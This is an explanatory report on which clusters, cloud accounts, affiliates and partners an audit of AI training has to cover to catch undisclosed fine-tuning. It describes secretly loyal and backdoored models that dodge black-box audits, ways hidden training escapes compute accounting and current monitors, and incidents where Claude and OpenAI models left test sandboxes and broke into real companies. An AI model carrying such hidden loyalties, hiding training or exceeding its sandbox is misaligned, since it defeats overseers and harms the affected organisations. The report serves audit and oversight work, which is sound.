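# Which clusters, cloud accounts and affiliates an audit of AI training must cover

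## What a process audit checks, and what its boundary leaves out

A process audit of an AI model examines how the developer made it. Auditors use the training code, logs, data and records of computer use to reconstruct the path from an untrained network to the product that customers use. Most outside scrutiny of AI instead tests what the finished model does, usually with no more access than an ordinary user has. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, reviewed the field as of December 2025 and found that auditing in their sense, with deep access to non-public records, did not yet exist. The closest examples they found were a few outside reviews of companies' own safety work, and they rate one of these, by the evaluation organisation METR, at the lowest of their four AI Assurance Levels.

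Every audit that works from records has a boundary, which is the set of machines, accounts, legal entities and people whose records it covers. Work that somebody does outside the audit boundary leaves no trace in anything the auditors read. This hardly matters for many questions about an AI company, but it matters a great deal when the question is whether somebody has hidden something in the model, because that person can choose to do it outside the boundary.

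*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, defines a secret loyalty as an undisclosed disposition, deliberately trained into a model, to advance a particular actor's interests. The principal is that actor, such as a hostile state or an executive at an AI company. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) describe a range that begins with crude political bias, which repeated prompting exposes fairly easily, runs through backdoors, where a trigger phrase sets off bad behaviour, and ends with the most sophisticated secret loyalties. They judged that models that scheme for a principal without any trigger were still beyond the technology, but perhaps not for long.

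Banerjee and Aarne rate states as the most likely attackers and insiders as moderately likely. They still single out executives, because senior people can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need. This complicates an audit, since the company supplies the list of machines and the person who signs it may be among those under suspicion.

### Why testing the finished model may not be enough

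An auditor could question the model instead of examining records. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tried this under controlled conditions. They took three sizes of Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an openly available family of models (1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters), and fine-tuned each, meaning they trained it further, on about 60,000 synthetic conversations. The resulting models encouraged a user towards violence or sabotage if the user already held extreme views and the act would help one particular politician. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants. In new conversations that met both conditions, the behaviour appeared about 70% of the time at every size. With a different politician, it appeared at most 1% of the time.

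Lamerton and Roger then acted as auditors with five levels of knowledge. A level 1 auditor knows only that models can have hidden objectives, and a level 2 auditor knows that these can include secret loyalties. A level 3 auditor also knows what triggers the behaviour. A level 4 auditor knows the principal but not the trigger, and a level 5 auditor knows both. For each model and level, they made 150 attempts using five techniques, which ranged from asking outright to writing the first words of the model's answer for it. They checked every apparent success by hand. The share of attempts that revealed the loyalty was as follows.

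| What the auditor knows | 1.5B | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels 1 to 3: at most the trigger | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Level 4: the principal | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| Level 5: the principal and the trigger | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

Untrained copies of the same models scored zero throughout. The figures are rates per attempt, so an auditor who knew the right name could keep asking and would probably get a hit within a few dozen tries. But an auditor wouldn't be given the name, and Lamerton and Roger think a brute-force search through even a moderately broad set of principals and triggers would take too many resources to be practical.

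They also ran Petri, an automated auditing agent that holds whole conversations with the model under test. At level 5 they found loyal behaviour in 40%, 50% and 40% of 20 runs at the three model sizes. But the untrained 1.5B model produced loyal-looking answers in 70% of its runs, so an auditor without a clean model for comparison could easily have flagged the wrong model.

The samples are small, and the study covers only black-box methods, which examine only a model's inputs and outputs. Lamerton and Roger point to earlier work in which simple probes of a model's internal activity caught planted backdoors, so an auditor with access to the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) may do better. Their results suggest that questioning a model and finding nothing wrong is weak evidence against a narrow loyalty that the questioner has no particular reason to suspect.

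Reading the training data gave a fair chance of detecting the poisoning, whereas interrogating the model gave almost none. Lamerton and Roger mixed poisoned conversations into ordinary chat data and had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate how concerning 100 random samples from each mix looked. When one conversation in eight was poisoned, 5 of the 7 samples with the top rating came from the poisoned set. The figure was 3 of 5 at one in sixteen and 1 of 3 at one in thirty-two. These counts are tiny, and cleverer poisoning may escape detection. Banerjee and Aarne cite an attack named Phantom Transfer, in which a model given a full description of the method still failed to filter out the bad samples.

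That is a good argument for looking at the process, as long as the audit covers every place the training data is stored. Haiku rated files that Lamerton and Roger gave it. If the poisoned conversations had been on a rented server and the monitor had seen only the company's own clean data store, it would have found nothing.

### How auditors reconstruct the training

The auditors start with a list of training runs, covering the big pre-training runs, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that come after, and experiments abandoned after a day. The list has to cover more than the flagship product. Brundage and colleagues describe AI companies as holding portfolios of models, including internal research versions, previews for partners, fine-tunes for single customers, and weights stored in a customer's own data centre. They use "portfolio blindness" to mean the mistake of clearing the best-behaved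 of these models and missing a riskier one.

Next the auditors tie each run to its code, its dataset, the checkpoint it started from and the checkpoints it produced. A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights that the developer saves at one point in training. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) borrows from earlier work by Shavit the idea of a "training transcript", a series of checkpoints saved during a run. With a transcript, an auditor can rerun part of the declared training and check whether it leads from one checkpoint to the next. The company has to explain any checkpoint that no run accounts for and any run that left no checkpoint.

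Then comes compute accounting, which means checking that the declared work adds up to the capacity of the declared machines. Compute here is processing capacity, mostly in the form of accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models. The unit is the accelerator-hour, one chip in use or available for one hour. The sum itself is simple:

unexplained hours = (listed accelerators × hours in the period) − (hours that the auditors can attribute to declared work or idleness)

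In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the data centre operator's argument is that too few unverified chip-hours are left over for a violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains why chips are better to count than electricity, which has too many other uses, or code and data, which take up so little physical space that they are easy to conceal. Brundage and colleagues add that a company that cannot account for its own compute may not understand its own activities, or may be trying to mislead the auditors.

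Auditing is hard even when the auditors hold the records. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), people audited detailed logs of research projects, some of which contained deliberate sabotage. Over 104 audits, they scored an AUROC of 0.588, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of the sabotaged projects from the honest ones. They identified the main mechanism of sabotage about a quarter of the time. The logs covered file changes and terminal activity but did not keep every version of large files such as checkpoints, and a real company's logs may well have the same gap.

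Physical measurement also has weaknesses. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a monitor that learns the pattern of electric current a chip draws during declared work and flags anything that differs too much. If a small amount of training is mixed into the examples of declared work used to set the monitor's threshold, the threshold rises until hidden training goes unflagged too.

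### Known machines and unknown machines

An auditor who wants to rule out hidden training must therefore check separately whether the known machines did only what the developer declared and whether there are machines the auditor does not know about.

Baker and colleagues make the same distinction in their scheme for verifying rules on AI. Their subgoal 2.A is to verify that nobody made undeclared large-scale use of declared clusters. Subgoal 2.B is to verify that there are no undeclared clusters, either standalone or inside a known data centre. They were writing mainly about agreements between states, and by "large-scale" they mean thousands of high-end chips running for months. A single company's fine-tune can fall far below that. They note that methods based on sampling and approximation may struggle to tell small violations from statistical noise. Their distinction applies to a company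 audit much better than their confidence in particular techniques does.

They also point out that a clear-thinking cheat will target the subgoal where detection is least likely, so the whole scheme's chance of detecting cheating is roughly that of its weakest part. Excellent work on 2.A therefore adds little if nobody does 2.B.

Suppose a developer declares 10,000 accelerators and the audit covers 30 days. Capacity is 10,000 × 24 × 30 = 7.2 million accelerator-hours. Suppose the auditors account for every one of those hours. During the same month, an employee rents 64 accelerators from another provider for 5 days and fine-tunes a copy of the model on them, which takes far less compute than training a model from scratch. That is 64 × 24 × 5 = 7,680 accelerator-hours, equal to about 0.1% of the declared total.

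The remainder is still zero, and the auditors' figure was exactly right. The rented chips count neither toward the capacity of the listed machines nor toward the hours that the auditors explained, so they don't affect the subtraction. The remainder would still be zero if the employee had rented 5,000 accelerators, although a bill of that size would be harder to hide.

If the employee runs the same job on the company's own cluster, the 7,680 hours must appear in the accounts, either in the remainder or under a false label. If the auditors tolerate 1% of unexplained time, which is 72,000 hours, the job fits within that tolerance nine times over. If better meters allowed a tolerance of 0.01%, or 720 hours, the auditors would have to notice the job. Better meters would not help with the rented machines.

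The compute inventory is the list of all compute inside the audit boundary. Reachable compute is any compute the developer or its staff could use for training, no matter who owns or pays for it. Off-book compute is reachable compute missing from the inventory, such as a personal cloud account or a cluster belonging to an affiliate. An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares an owner with it.

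An inventory is complete when nothing that belongs on it is missing. Completeness is much harder to check than accuracy. To test accuracy, an auditor picks an entry and checks whether the machine exists and matches its description, but a missing machine has no entry to pick. The auditor also cannot require a list of all the compute that staff could use, because almost any engineer with a credit card can rent some accelerators, and the list would be endless.

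So somebody has to decide where to draw the boundary and what evidence to accept that it is in the right place. Broadly there are four views:

1. Auditors should accept the scope that the developer declares, examine it well, and state plainly in their report what they did not examine.
2. Auditors should follow the developer's control, and require an inventory of everything the developer owns, directs or can use, whoever's name is on the contract.
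3. Auditors should ask the suppliers, seeking external confirmation (evidence straight from a third party such as a cloud provider) of what the developer and its affiliates have bought or rented, and should look for the hardware itself.
4. Auditors should trace the weights instead of counting machines, and demand a provenance record, a chain of records that links the deployed model to the checkpoints, data and runs behind it, so that a model which came back from 64 rented accelerators would stand out because no declared run had produced it.

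## Where undisclosed fine-tuning could run

The employee's 64 rented accelerators are one example of compute that an audit could miss. Such compute comes in roughly five kinds: clusters the developer owns or leases but doesn't list, capacity it rents from cloud companies, affiliates' compute, compute belonging to partners such as contractors and customers, and accounts that employees open for themselves.

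A hidden fine-tune might need little data, compute or money. In an experiment at Anthropic, researchers trained models to behave badly only when a trigger word appeared. Banerjee, in *Secretly Loyal AIs*, estimates that this training used about 10 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and would cost about $30 on OpenAI's fine-tuning service. He assumes that a sophisticated loyalty would take at least a hundred times as much data, compute and money, so it would cost at least about $3,000. That multiplier is a guess, and Banerjee isn't sure the method would work for a sophisticated loyalty at all. The price also applies to a service where the customer never holds the weights. Anyone who wanted to alter an unreleased model would need a copy of its weights, the training data and the chips in one place.

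The five kinds of compute differ in who controls them, who pays, what has to move there, and which records remain afterwards.

| Kind of compute | Who controls it | Who pays | What has to move there | Records it leaves | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlisted clusters that the developer owns or leases | The developer | The developer | Weights and data, but only within the company | Purchase and lease contracts, asset register, power bills, job logs | The developer, with copies of some at the lessor, chip seller and site operator |
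| Capacity rented from cloud companies and smaller GPU providers | The provider runs the machines, and the developer's account holders run the jobs | The developer | Weights and data, unless the provider already stores them | Contracts, invoices, usage meters, account and transfer logs | The provider, and the developer's finance and security teams |
| Compute of parents, subsidiaries and sister companies | The affiliate | The affiliate, which may charge the developer | Weights and data, from one company to another | The affiliate's asset register and job logs, charges between the companies | The affiliate, and whoever audits its accounts |
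| Compute of research labs, contractors, evaluators and customers | The partner | The partner, or the developer through a fee | Weights and data, unless the partner already holds the weights | The partner's job logs, the contract, the developer's record of access it granted | Mostly the partner |
| Accounts that employees open | The employee | The employee, an expense claim, or free credits | Weights and data, out of the company's storage | Customer file, card payments, usage meters, the company's download logs | The provider and the bank, while the developer has the download logs |

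For affiliates, partners and employees' accounts, companies and people who may have no agreement with the auditor hold most of the evidence. They may also refuse to share it, and the idea of asking the suppliers largely depends on whether they would.

### Clusters that the developer owns or leases

A list of the machines a company owns can be incomplete, because frontier developers often depend on machines they don't own. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is unusually well documented because it published a prospectus, the document required before a public share sale, in October 2026. In an earlier confidential draft, the company said it was moving from a cloud-only model toward dedicated data centres and chips that it leases directly, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. The published version names eight suppliers. The amounts below come from Tom's Hardware's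 *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. GPUs are the accelerators that Nvidia and AMD sell, while TPUs are Google's in-house design and Trainium is Amazon's.

| Supplier | Hardware | Amount | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Google TPUs, on equipment leases | About $161.2 billion in rent | Five-year leases, with some capacity online in 2026 |
| SpaceXAI | Nvidia GPUs | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 |
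| Google | TPUs | At least $114.5 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Amazon | Amazon's cloud, including Trainium | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Microsoft | Microsoft's cloud, with Nvidia GPUs | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 |
| Nscale | Nvidia GPUs | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 |
| Lambda | Nvidia GPUs | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 |
| AMD | AMD GPUs | Expected to exceed $20 billion | First capacity in 2027 |

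This list is still incomplete. Anthropic mentions other deals without describing them, and it left the total blank. It expects to take another $125 billion to $150 billion of TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031, and it buys short-term compute when demand exceeds supply. Tom's Hardware added the named deals up to about $782 billion to $807 billion. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* relays Fortune's total of $542 billion to $567 billion from the same prospectus. The totals presumably differ because the outlets counted different commitments.

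The list also changed quickly. The draft that Reuters saw in late September covered six partners, not including Nscale or Lambda. The ceiling on the SpaceXAI deal rose from $84.5 billion in the draft to $120.5 billion in the published version. An auditor who had checked the compute inventory against the draft would have been missing two suppliers when the filing became public. Anthropic published all of this itself, so it was not concealing anything.

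Under a strategy that Anthropic calls Anthropic Direct, partners supply the property, power and day-to-day operation of a data centre, and Anthropic leases the computing capacity inside. One company may therefore hold the building and the electricity contract and another the chips, while Anthropic decides what runs on them. If an auditor asked for "data centres that you own", Anthropic could honestly leave such a site out. Avoiding such omissions is part of the reason for the view that auditors should follow the developer's control.

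An audit that leaves out machines used to answer customers' questions could also miss training. Anthropic runs all of its compute as one common pool, so a machine that serves customers this week could be training a model next week. The company hasn't published how it divides the pool between uses, but Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of its $8.95 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. Brundage and colleagues include compute allocation among the non-public records that auditors should see, and it would be hard to audit a company that pools its compute without those records.

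Anthropic has its own software that spreads work across all these suppliers' chips. The software's logs would be a good place to start an audit, because they could show jobs on Trainium, TPUs and GPUs together. They would help much less with a cluster that wasn't connected to the software.

### Capacity rented from cloud companies and smaller providers

When a developer rents computing power, the provider owns the hardware and meters its use, so both companies have records of the transaction. For a very large contract, the provider's record may even be public. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note from an investment-data firm, reports that SpaceX's share prospectus confirmed its deal to supply Anthropic with more than 220,000 GPUs from Colossus, a giant cluster, at $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. An auditor could have found this supplier in the prospectus even if Anthropic had left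 it off its list.

That works because the deal was big enough that SpaceX's investors needed to know about it. At $2 an hour per accelerator, the rental price the Chinese developer DeepSeek used in a 2024 cost estimate, the five-day job on 64 accelerators would cost about $15,400. Anthropic's average monthly compute bill in the first half of 2026 was nearly $1.5 billion, about 100,000 times as much. No shareholder document would mention the smaller sum, and the company's finance staff might never look at it. The provider's billing and account records would still show the customer, the hours and the machines.

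Transferring weights may also leave a trace. If a developer sends its model to a new provider, the developer's network logs should show a very large outgoing copy, which it should be able to explain. If the developer already trains or serves the model at a provider, the weights may already be there, and a job in another account might involve no unusual transfer. An auditor would therefore want to know the name of each provider and every account linked to the developer at each known provider.

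The line between a supplier and an affiliate is also less clear than the table suggests. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that they and Microsoft also sell it computing power, resell Claude and compete with it. AMD has agreed to supply Anthropic with chips and to buy up to $5 billion of its stock. A minority investor doesn't normally control a company, so these firms may fall outside any test based on control. Somebody could still alter a model on their machines, though, and they have commercial reasons to be careful about what they tell an auditor.

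### Compute of parents, subsidiaries and sister companies

An auditor who examined only DeepSeek's own purchases could miss hardware on the books of High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that financed the company. According to The Edge Singapore, High-Flyer had amassed 10,000 Nvidia GPUs in 2021, before the United States banned exports of advanced chips to China.

The argument over DeepSeek's compute began with the company's December 2024 technical report on its V3 model. DeepSeek reported that the official training used 2,048 Nvidia H800 GPUs for about 2.79 million GPU-hours, which would have cost about $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. It said these figures excluded earlier research and experiments. The GPU count and GPU-hours are consistent, since 2,048 GPUs running around the clock would take about 57 days to reach that total.

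SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Nvidia chips of the generation that includes the H800, and said that DeepSeek and High-Flyer shared computing resources. This estimate and DeepSeek's account could both be right, because DeepSeek described one training run and SemiAnalysis estimated all the chips the company could use. In 57 days, 50,000 chips provide about 68 million chip-hours, of which the V3 run would take about 4%. If those chips exist, an auditor who verified every hour of the V3 run would still not know how the other 96% was used.

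More recent claims go further and are harder to check. In Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), an unnamed senior Trump administration official alleged that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwell chips, Nvidia's most advanced, which the United States doesn't allow Nvidia to sell to China. The official thought the chips were probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia and expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs that it had used them. The official wouldn't say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek got the chips.

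Tom's Hardware reported that six unnamed sources had earlier told The Information, a technology news outlet, that DeepSeek was involved in smuggling Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Nvidia dismissed the story as far-fetched. According to The Decoder, Nvidia also told Bloomberg that it had no evidence of the sites the sources described but followed up on any report of smuggling.

The allegation of concealment may be true, but the public evidence for it consists of anonymous statements, one of them from a government that has its own dispute with China over chips. The allegation concerns where the hardware came from, and nobody in these reports accuses DeepSeek of hiding what it trained its models to do. That distinction matters less to an auditor than it might seem, because a company that can't admit to owning a cluster can't list it in an inventory either, even if the work done there is harmless.

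No outsider has published a verified list of the chips that DeepSeek and High-Flyer can use. The Decoder reports that DeepSeek probably also has older Nvidia chips and that it has experimented with Huawei chips. In September 2026, The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* relayed a Bloomberg report of a planned site of roughly one gigawatt that could begin partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028. DeepSeek hasn't confirmed the report.

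Joint projects can also make ownership unclear, even when no one suspects smuggling. Reuters reports that OpenAI expects to share the costs of Stargate, its $500 billion infrastructure plan, with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX. A cluster that four companies pay for could appear in the records of any of them. If an auditor asks OpenAI only about its own subsidiaries, whether the answer includes that cluster will depend on the deal's legal structure.

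### Compute of partners

Frontier developers give many outsiders access to their models, including research labs, contractors, firms that test for dangerous abilities, and customers who store the weights in their own data centres. The clearest evidence of how well developers know these partners' machines comes from several accidents in 2026 at Irregular, an Israeli company that tests AI models for hacking skills. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* puts its staff at about 35 people, who work with models still in development.

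Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of the company's own hacking tests. The review began two days after OpenAI disclosed, on 21 July, that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude had got into the systems of real organisations.

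In each test, Claude had to break into a machine in a fictional network and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions told Claude it had no internet access, but a setup mistake gave it access, and Anthropic says neither company knew. In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's web address, and Claude attacked the real company, taking passwords and reaching several hundred rows of its data. In another, Claude uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. In the third, Claude broke into a real company's application and stopped when it worked out the target was real.

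Other developers had the same problem at the same contractor. Tech Trenches' *How Four AI Labs Breached Nine Real Companies* reports that OpenAI disclosed an incident on 4 August and Meta on 5 August. Google confirmed on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* had asked, that its Gemini model had reached three companies in May. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Irregular says it told all four labs in late July. The company declined to go into details when Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, asked in early August whether the flaw had affected other clients. In November its chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed isolation controls that nobody had configured for the tests. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) reports that he said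 Irregular fixed them the same day.

The incidents show that a developer can be wrong for months about a partner's machines. The earliest Anthropic case dates from January 2026, and Anthropic learned of the open connection in July. If an auditor had asked in May whether the test environment was sealed, Anthropic would presumably have said yes in good faith. Anthropic also says that these tests ran on dedicated infrastructure, separate from its sensitive internal systems, so an audit of those systems would not have covered the machines. The incidents don't show that anybody could have fine-tuned Claude or Gemini at Irregular, because they happened during tests, which a contractor can run through a remote connection without holding the weights.

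None of the published accounts describes anyone deliberately hiding the open connection. The companies disclosed it at very different speeds. Google looks worst because it said nothing publicly until September, although it had notified the three organisations and the US authorities. Late publication is a fair complaint, but it is different from keeping machines off a list.

A commentary in SC Media, a cybersecurity publication, argues that a customer's contract often doesn't cover the evaluator's infrastructure. It recommends that evaluators keep a dated record of every run, including the version of the test environment, its network rules, the model's configuration and whether other customers shared the machines. The advice is for companies that buy security tests, but an auditor looking for hidden training would want the same records, plus chip-hours, from any partner that holds the model's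 weights.

Anthropic's own review shows that a company's first search of its records can be incomplete. In a later assessment, Anthropic said its first search had missed a set of transcripts (logs of what Claude did in each run) in which Claude also had internet access. Staff found them in August while gathering material for a planned investigation by METR, an outside evaluator. The missing set contained a fourth incident, from January, which the company disclosed on 9 September. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times the original number. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

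A company's list of incidents can be incomplete without anyone hiding anything. Anthropic's first list missed some, even though the company had every reason to find them all and was searching its own records. The gap emerged because someone had to prepare the files for an outsider, which supports auditing even when the audit begins with the company's own list.

### Accounts that employees open

Some employees rent servers for ordinary reasons. In March 2026, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal server rented from Amazon. The server held a key to the organisation's general account for publicly available models (METR, 2026). The researcher had meant the site to be reachable only after a Google login, but a flaw in the app, which an AI system had largely written, switched the login off without warning. An attacker found the site, got the key, and used about $600,000 worth of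 credits over three weeks.

METR gives three reasons for not noticing sooner. Its staff were used to heavy usage and strange error messages, its dashboard didn't show everyone the requests that had hit usage limits, and the developer of the models had given METR the credits for free. Auditors who look for hidden compute through spending records could miss such usage, because it produced no bill. METR eventually recognised that the extra usage didn't belong to any evaluation and traced it to the personal server. It has since tightened its rules on putting its credentials or data on machines it doesn't run.

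As far as METR could establish, the attacker took no weights and trained nothing, and METR doesn't describe any concealment by the researcher. But the case shows how far from a developer the relevant machine can be. The developer had given access to an evaluator, and the evaluator's researcher had put a key on a personal account with a cloud company that had no reason to connect the account to either organisation. An accurate inventory of the developer's own clusters wouldn't have included that machine.

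An employee has to copy a model's weights out of company storage before training the model elsewhere, so the developer's download logs are the most useful trace. This works only if the company keeps such logs and the employee can't edit them, which is less safe to assume of an executive or a senior engineer.

None of these cases involves somebody training a secret loyalty on machines outside an audit. Lamerton and Roger studied loyal models that they had made themselves for research. The absence of known cases is only weak reassurance, because the evidence of a real one would mostly be in records that nobody has asked to see. Attackers may also have had little reason to try. Banerjee argued that a loyalty planted in Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, would have gained them nothing of value because the model wasn't capable enough to act on it. Developers have since released considerably more capable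 models.

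## First view: audit what the developer declares and state the limits

On the first view, the auditor should agree with the developer on a list of what to audit, examine everything on it and publish what the list leaves out. The auditor shouldn't go looking for other personal cloud accounts and affiliates' clusters, because it could spend years searching and still not know whether any remained.

### The case for a declared boundary

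Auditors are short of time. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had a total of six days on site. They had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they rated as significantly worse than that of human researchers. Three experts couldn't read all the records of one incident, and searching for undeclared machines as well would leave them even less time to read.

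Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs made a similar point about METR's later work at Anthropic. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he commented in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He meant this as a criticism, but it is also a reason to check only a few things and check them properly.

A declared boundary also makes it easier for a developer to give outsiders access. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as compute or training information, is commercially sensitive. Instead, it gives evaluators deep access, and they publish evidence and conclusions. Evaluators have built procedures for handling such material. METR (2026) sorts what it receives into six confidentiality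 levels and keeps the most sensitive information from most of its staff. An auditor who wanted to inspect every supplier, customer and employee account would need secrets from people who had never agreed to an audit.

An auditor can agree on the scope with the developer and still be critical. METR (2026) reviewed the AI research and development part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected in particular to a survey of how staff used the model, which it thought gave little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. When reviewing another report, on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work, METR (2026) saw the unredacted text and assessed whether it agreed with Anthropic's public reasons for the redactions.

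Another argument for this view is that it keeps audit reports honest. Auditors can support a statement such as "we reconciled every accelerator-hour on these four clusters between March and June", but not "nobody trained this model in secret", and a report that implied the second would mislead its readers. OpenAI similarly says that the most useful reports on model evaluations specify which claim the test was meant to check and what evidence there is that the result is valid.

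### What the four assurance levels can detect

The value of a limited audit depends on how deeply the auditors look inside the boundary. Brundage and colleagues set out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to grade this depth. The costs are their rough estimates, and for the last two dates they assume that significant investment began soon after January 2026.

| Level | Duration | Evidence about compute | Estimated cost | Readiness expected in January 2026 |
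|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | The company's own statements about its training | $300,000 to $600,000 | Achievable already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Compute allocation records and samples of training logs | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Detailed logs, compute accounting with cryptographic records of training, continuous monitoring of compute use | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
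| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across the infrastructure, checks on the hardware itself, short-notice inspections, rewards for whistleblowers who reveal unaccounted compute | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

An AAL-1 audit can't detect undisclosed training runs or any deliberate concealment, because the auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. An AAL-2 audit can't detect undisclosed runs either. The auditors see compute allocation records, but they look at samples and assume that the samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving them. Brundage and colleagues use accounting terms to say that the lower levels can find errors but are less likely to find fraud.

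At AAL-3, auditors could detect undisclosed major training runs if the compute accounting is adequate. Brundage and colleagues' sample conclusion for this level is that no undisclosed run exceeded "the agreed threshold", so the runs it rules out depend on where that threshold is set. If the threshold were 1,000 accelerators running for 30 days (720,000 accelerator-hours), the employee's job on 64 rented accelerators (7,680 accelerator-hours) would be about 1% of it.

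AAL-4 is meant to catch relatively small hidden runs. Many of its tools, such as tamper-evident logs and tests of hardware samples, work only on machines that the auditors know about. Its rewards for whistleblowers are an exception because they could reveal machines the auditors don't know about. Brundage and colleagues regard AAL-4 as infeasible today and AAL-3 as at least very difficult.

They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, but argue that audits should ultimately cover the whole company. By their own account, then, the audits they recommend for now would miss a secret fine-tune. Starting with these audits is reasonable if the main worry is carelessness, but they are poorly suited to finding a secret loyalty, which somebody plants on purpose.

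Cost doesn't explain why developers would stop at the lower levels, since $1 million would pay for about half an hour of Anthropic's compute at its average spending in the first half of 2026. Trained evaluators and agreed methods seem harder to obtain than money.

Readiness has improved since January, though less than the table suggests it should have. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-2 needed investment in standard methods and in ways to protect trade secrets. Anthropic has made a lot of progress on protecting trade secrets by letting METR work inside the company. But in September it acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. OpenAI told NPR much the same in November. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation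 capacity over five years, which could speed progress. For now, AAL-2 audits are not yet routine and AAL-3 still looks distant.

### The embedded assessments of 2026

An embedded assessment places outside evaluators inside a developer, with access to its internal systems and staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the usual reason for doing this, which is that tests on the final version of a model come too late to catch problems that arise earlier in development. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same.

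Anthropic announced its first full arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to a Reuters story published by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They don't have access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks about its architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. It adds that Anthropic generally intends to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. The six work apart from their METR colleagues, who can't see what they are doing.

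Anthropic is building three tiers of access for evaluators. First-tier evaluators do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in this tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute in public. Third-tier evaluators have similar publication rights and the same access as an employee. METR is the only one so far.

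OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and covers four organisations. Two of them are new here. Transluce is a nonprofit lab that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire specialises in examining what happens inside a model. The table compares these assessments with the two at Anthropic.

| Assessment | Team and terms | Subject | Compute records |
|---|---|---|---|
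| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | Risks, incidents and company practices | Not among the excluded categories, and not publicly confirmed |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Narrow review, with approval needed to publish | One chapter of a risk report | Outside the subject |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to subvert their developer's controls | Not on the published access list |
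| METR at OpenAI | Less than METR had proposed | Alignment and monitoring, centred on the largest reinforcement learning run | Not on OpenAI's general access list |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Not on the published access list |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Researchers working with Goodfire's own analysis platform | Model internals during training runs | Not on OpenAI's general access list |

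ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's general list, which covers model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documentation and discussions with staff. An evaluator could learn something about compute from the code or from an engineer. But OpenAI's list includes neither an inventory of clusters, cloud accounts and bills nor the machines of affiliates or contractors.

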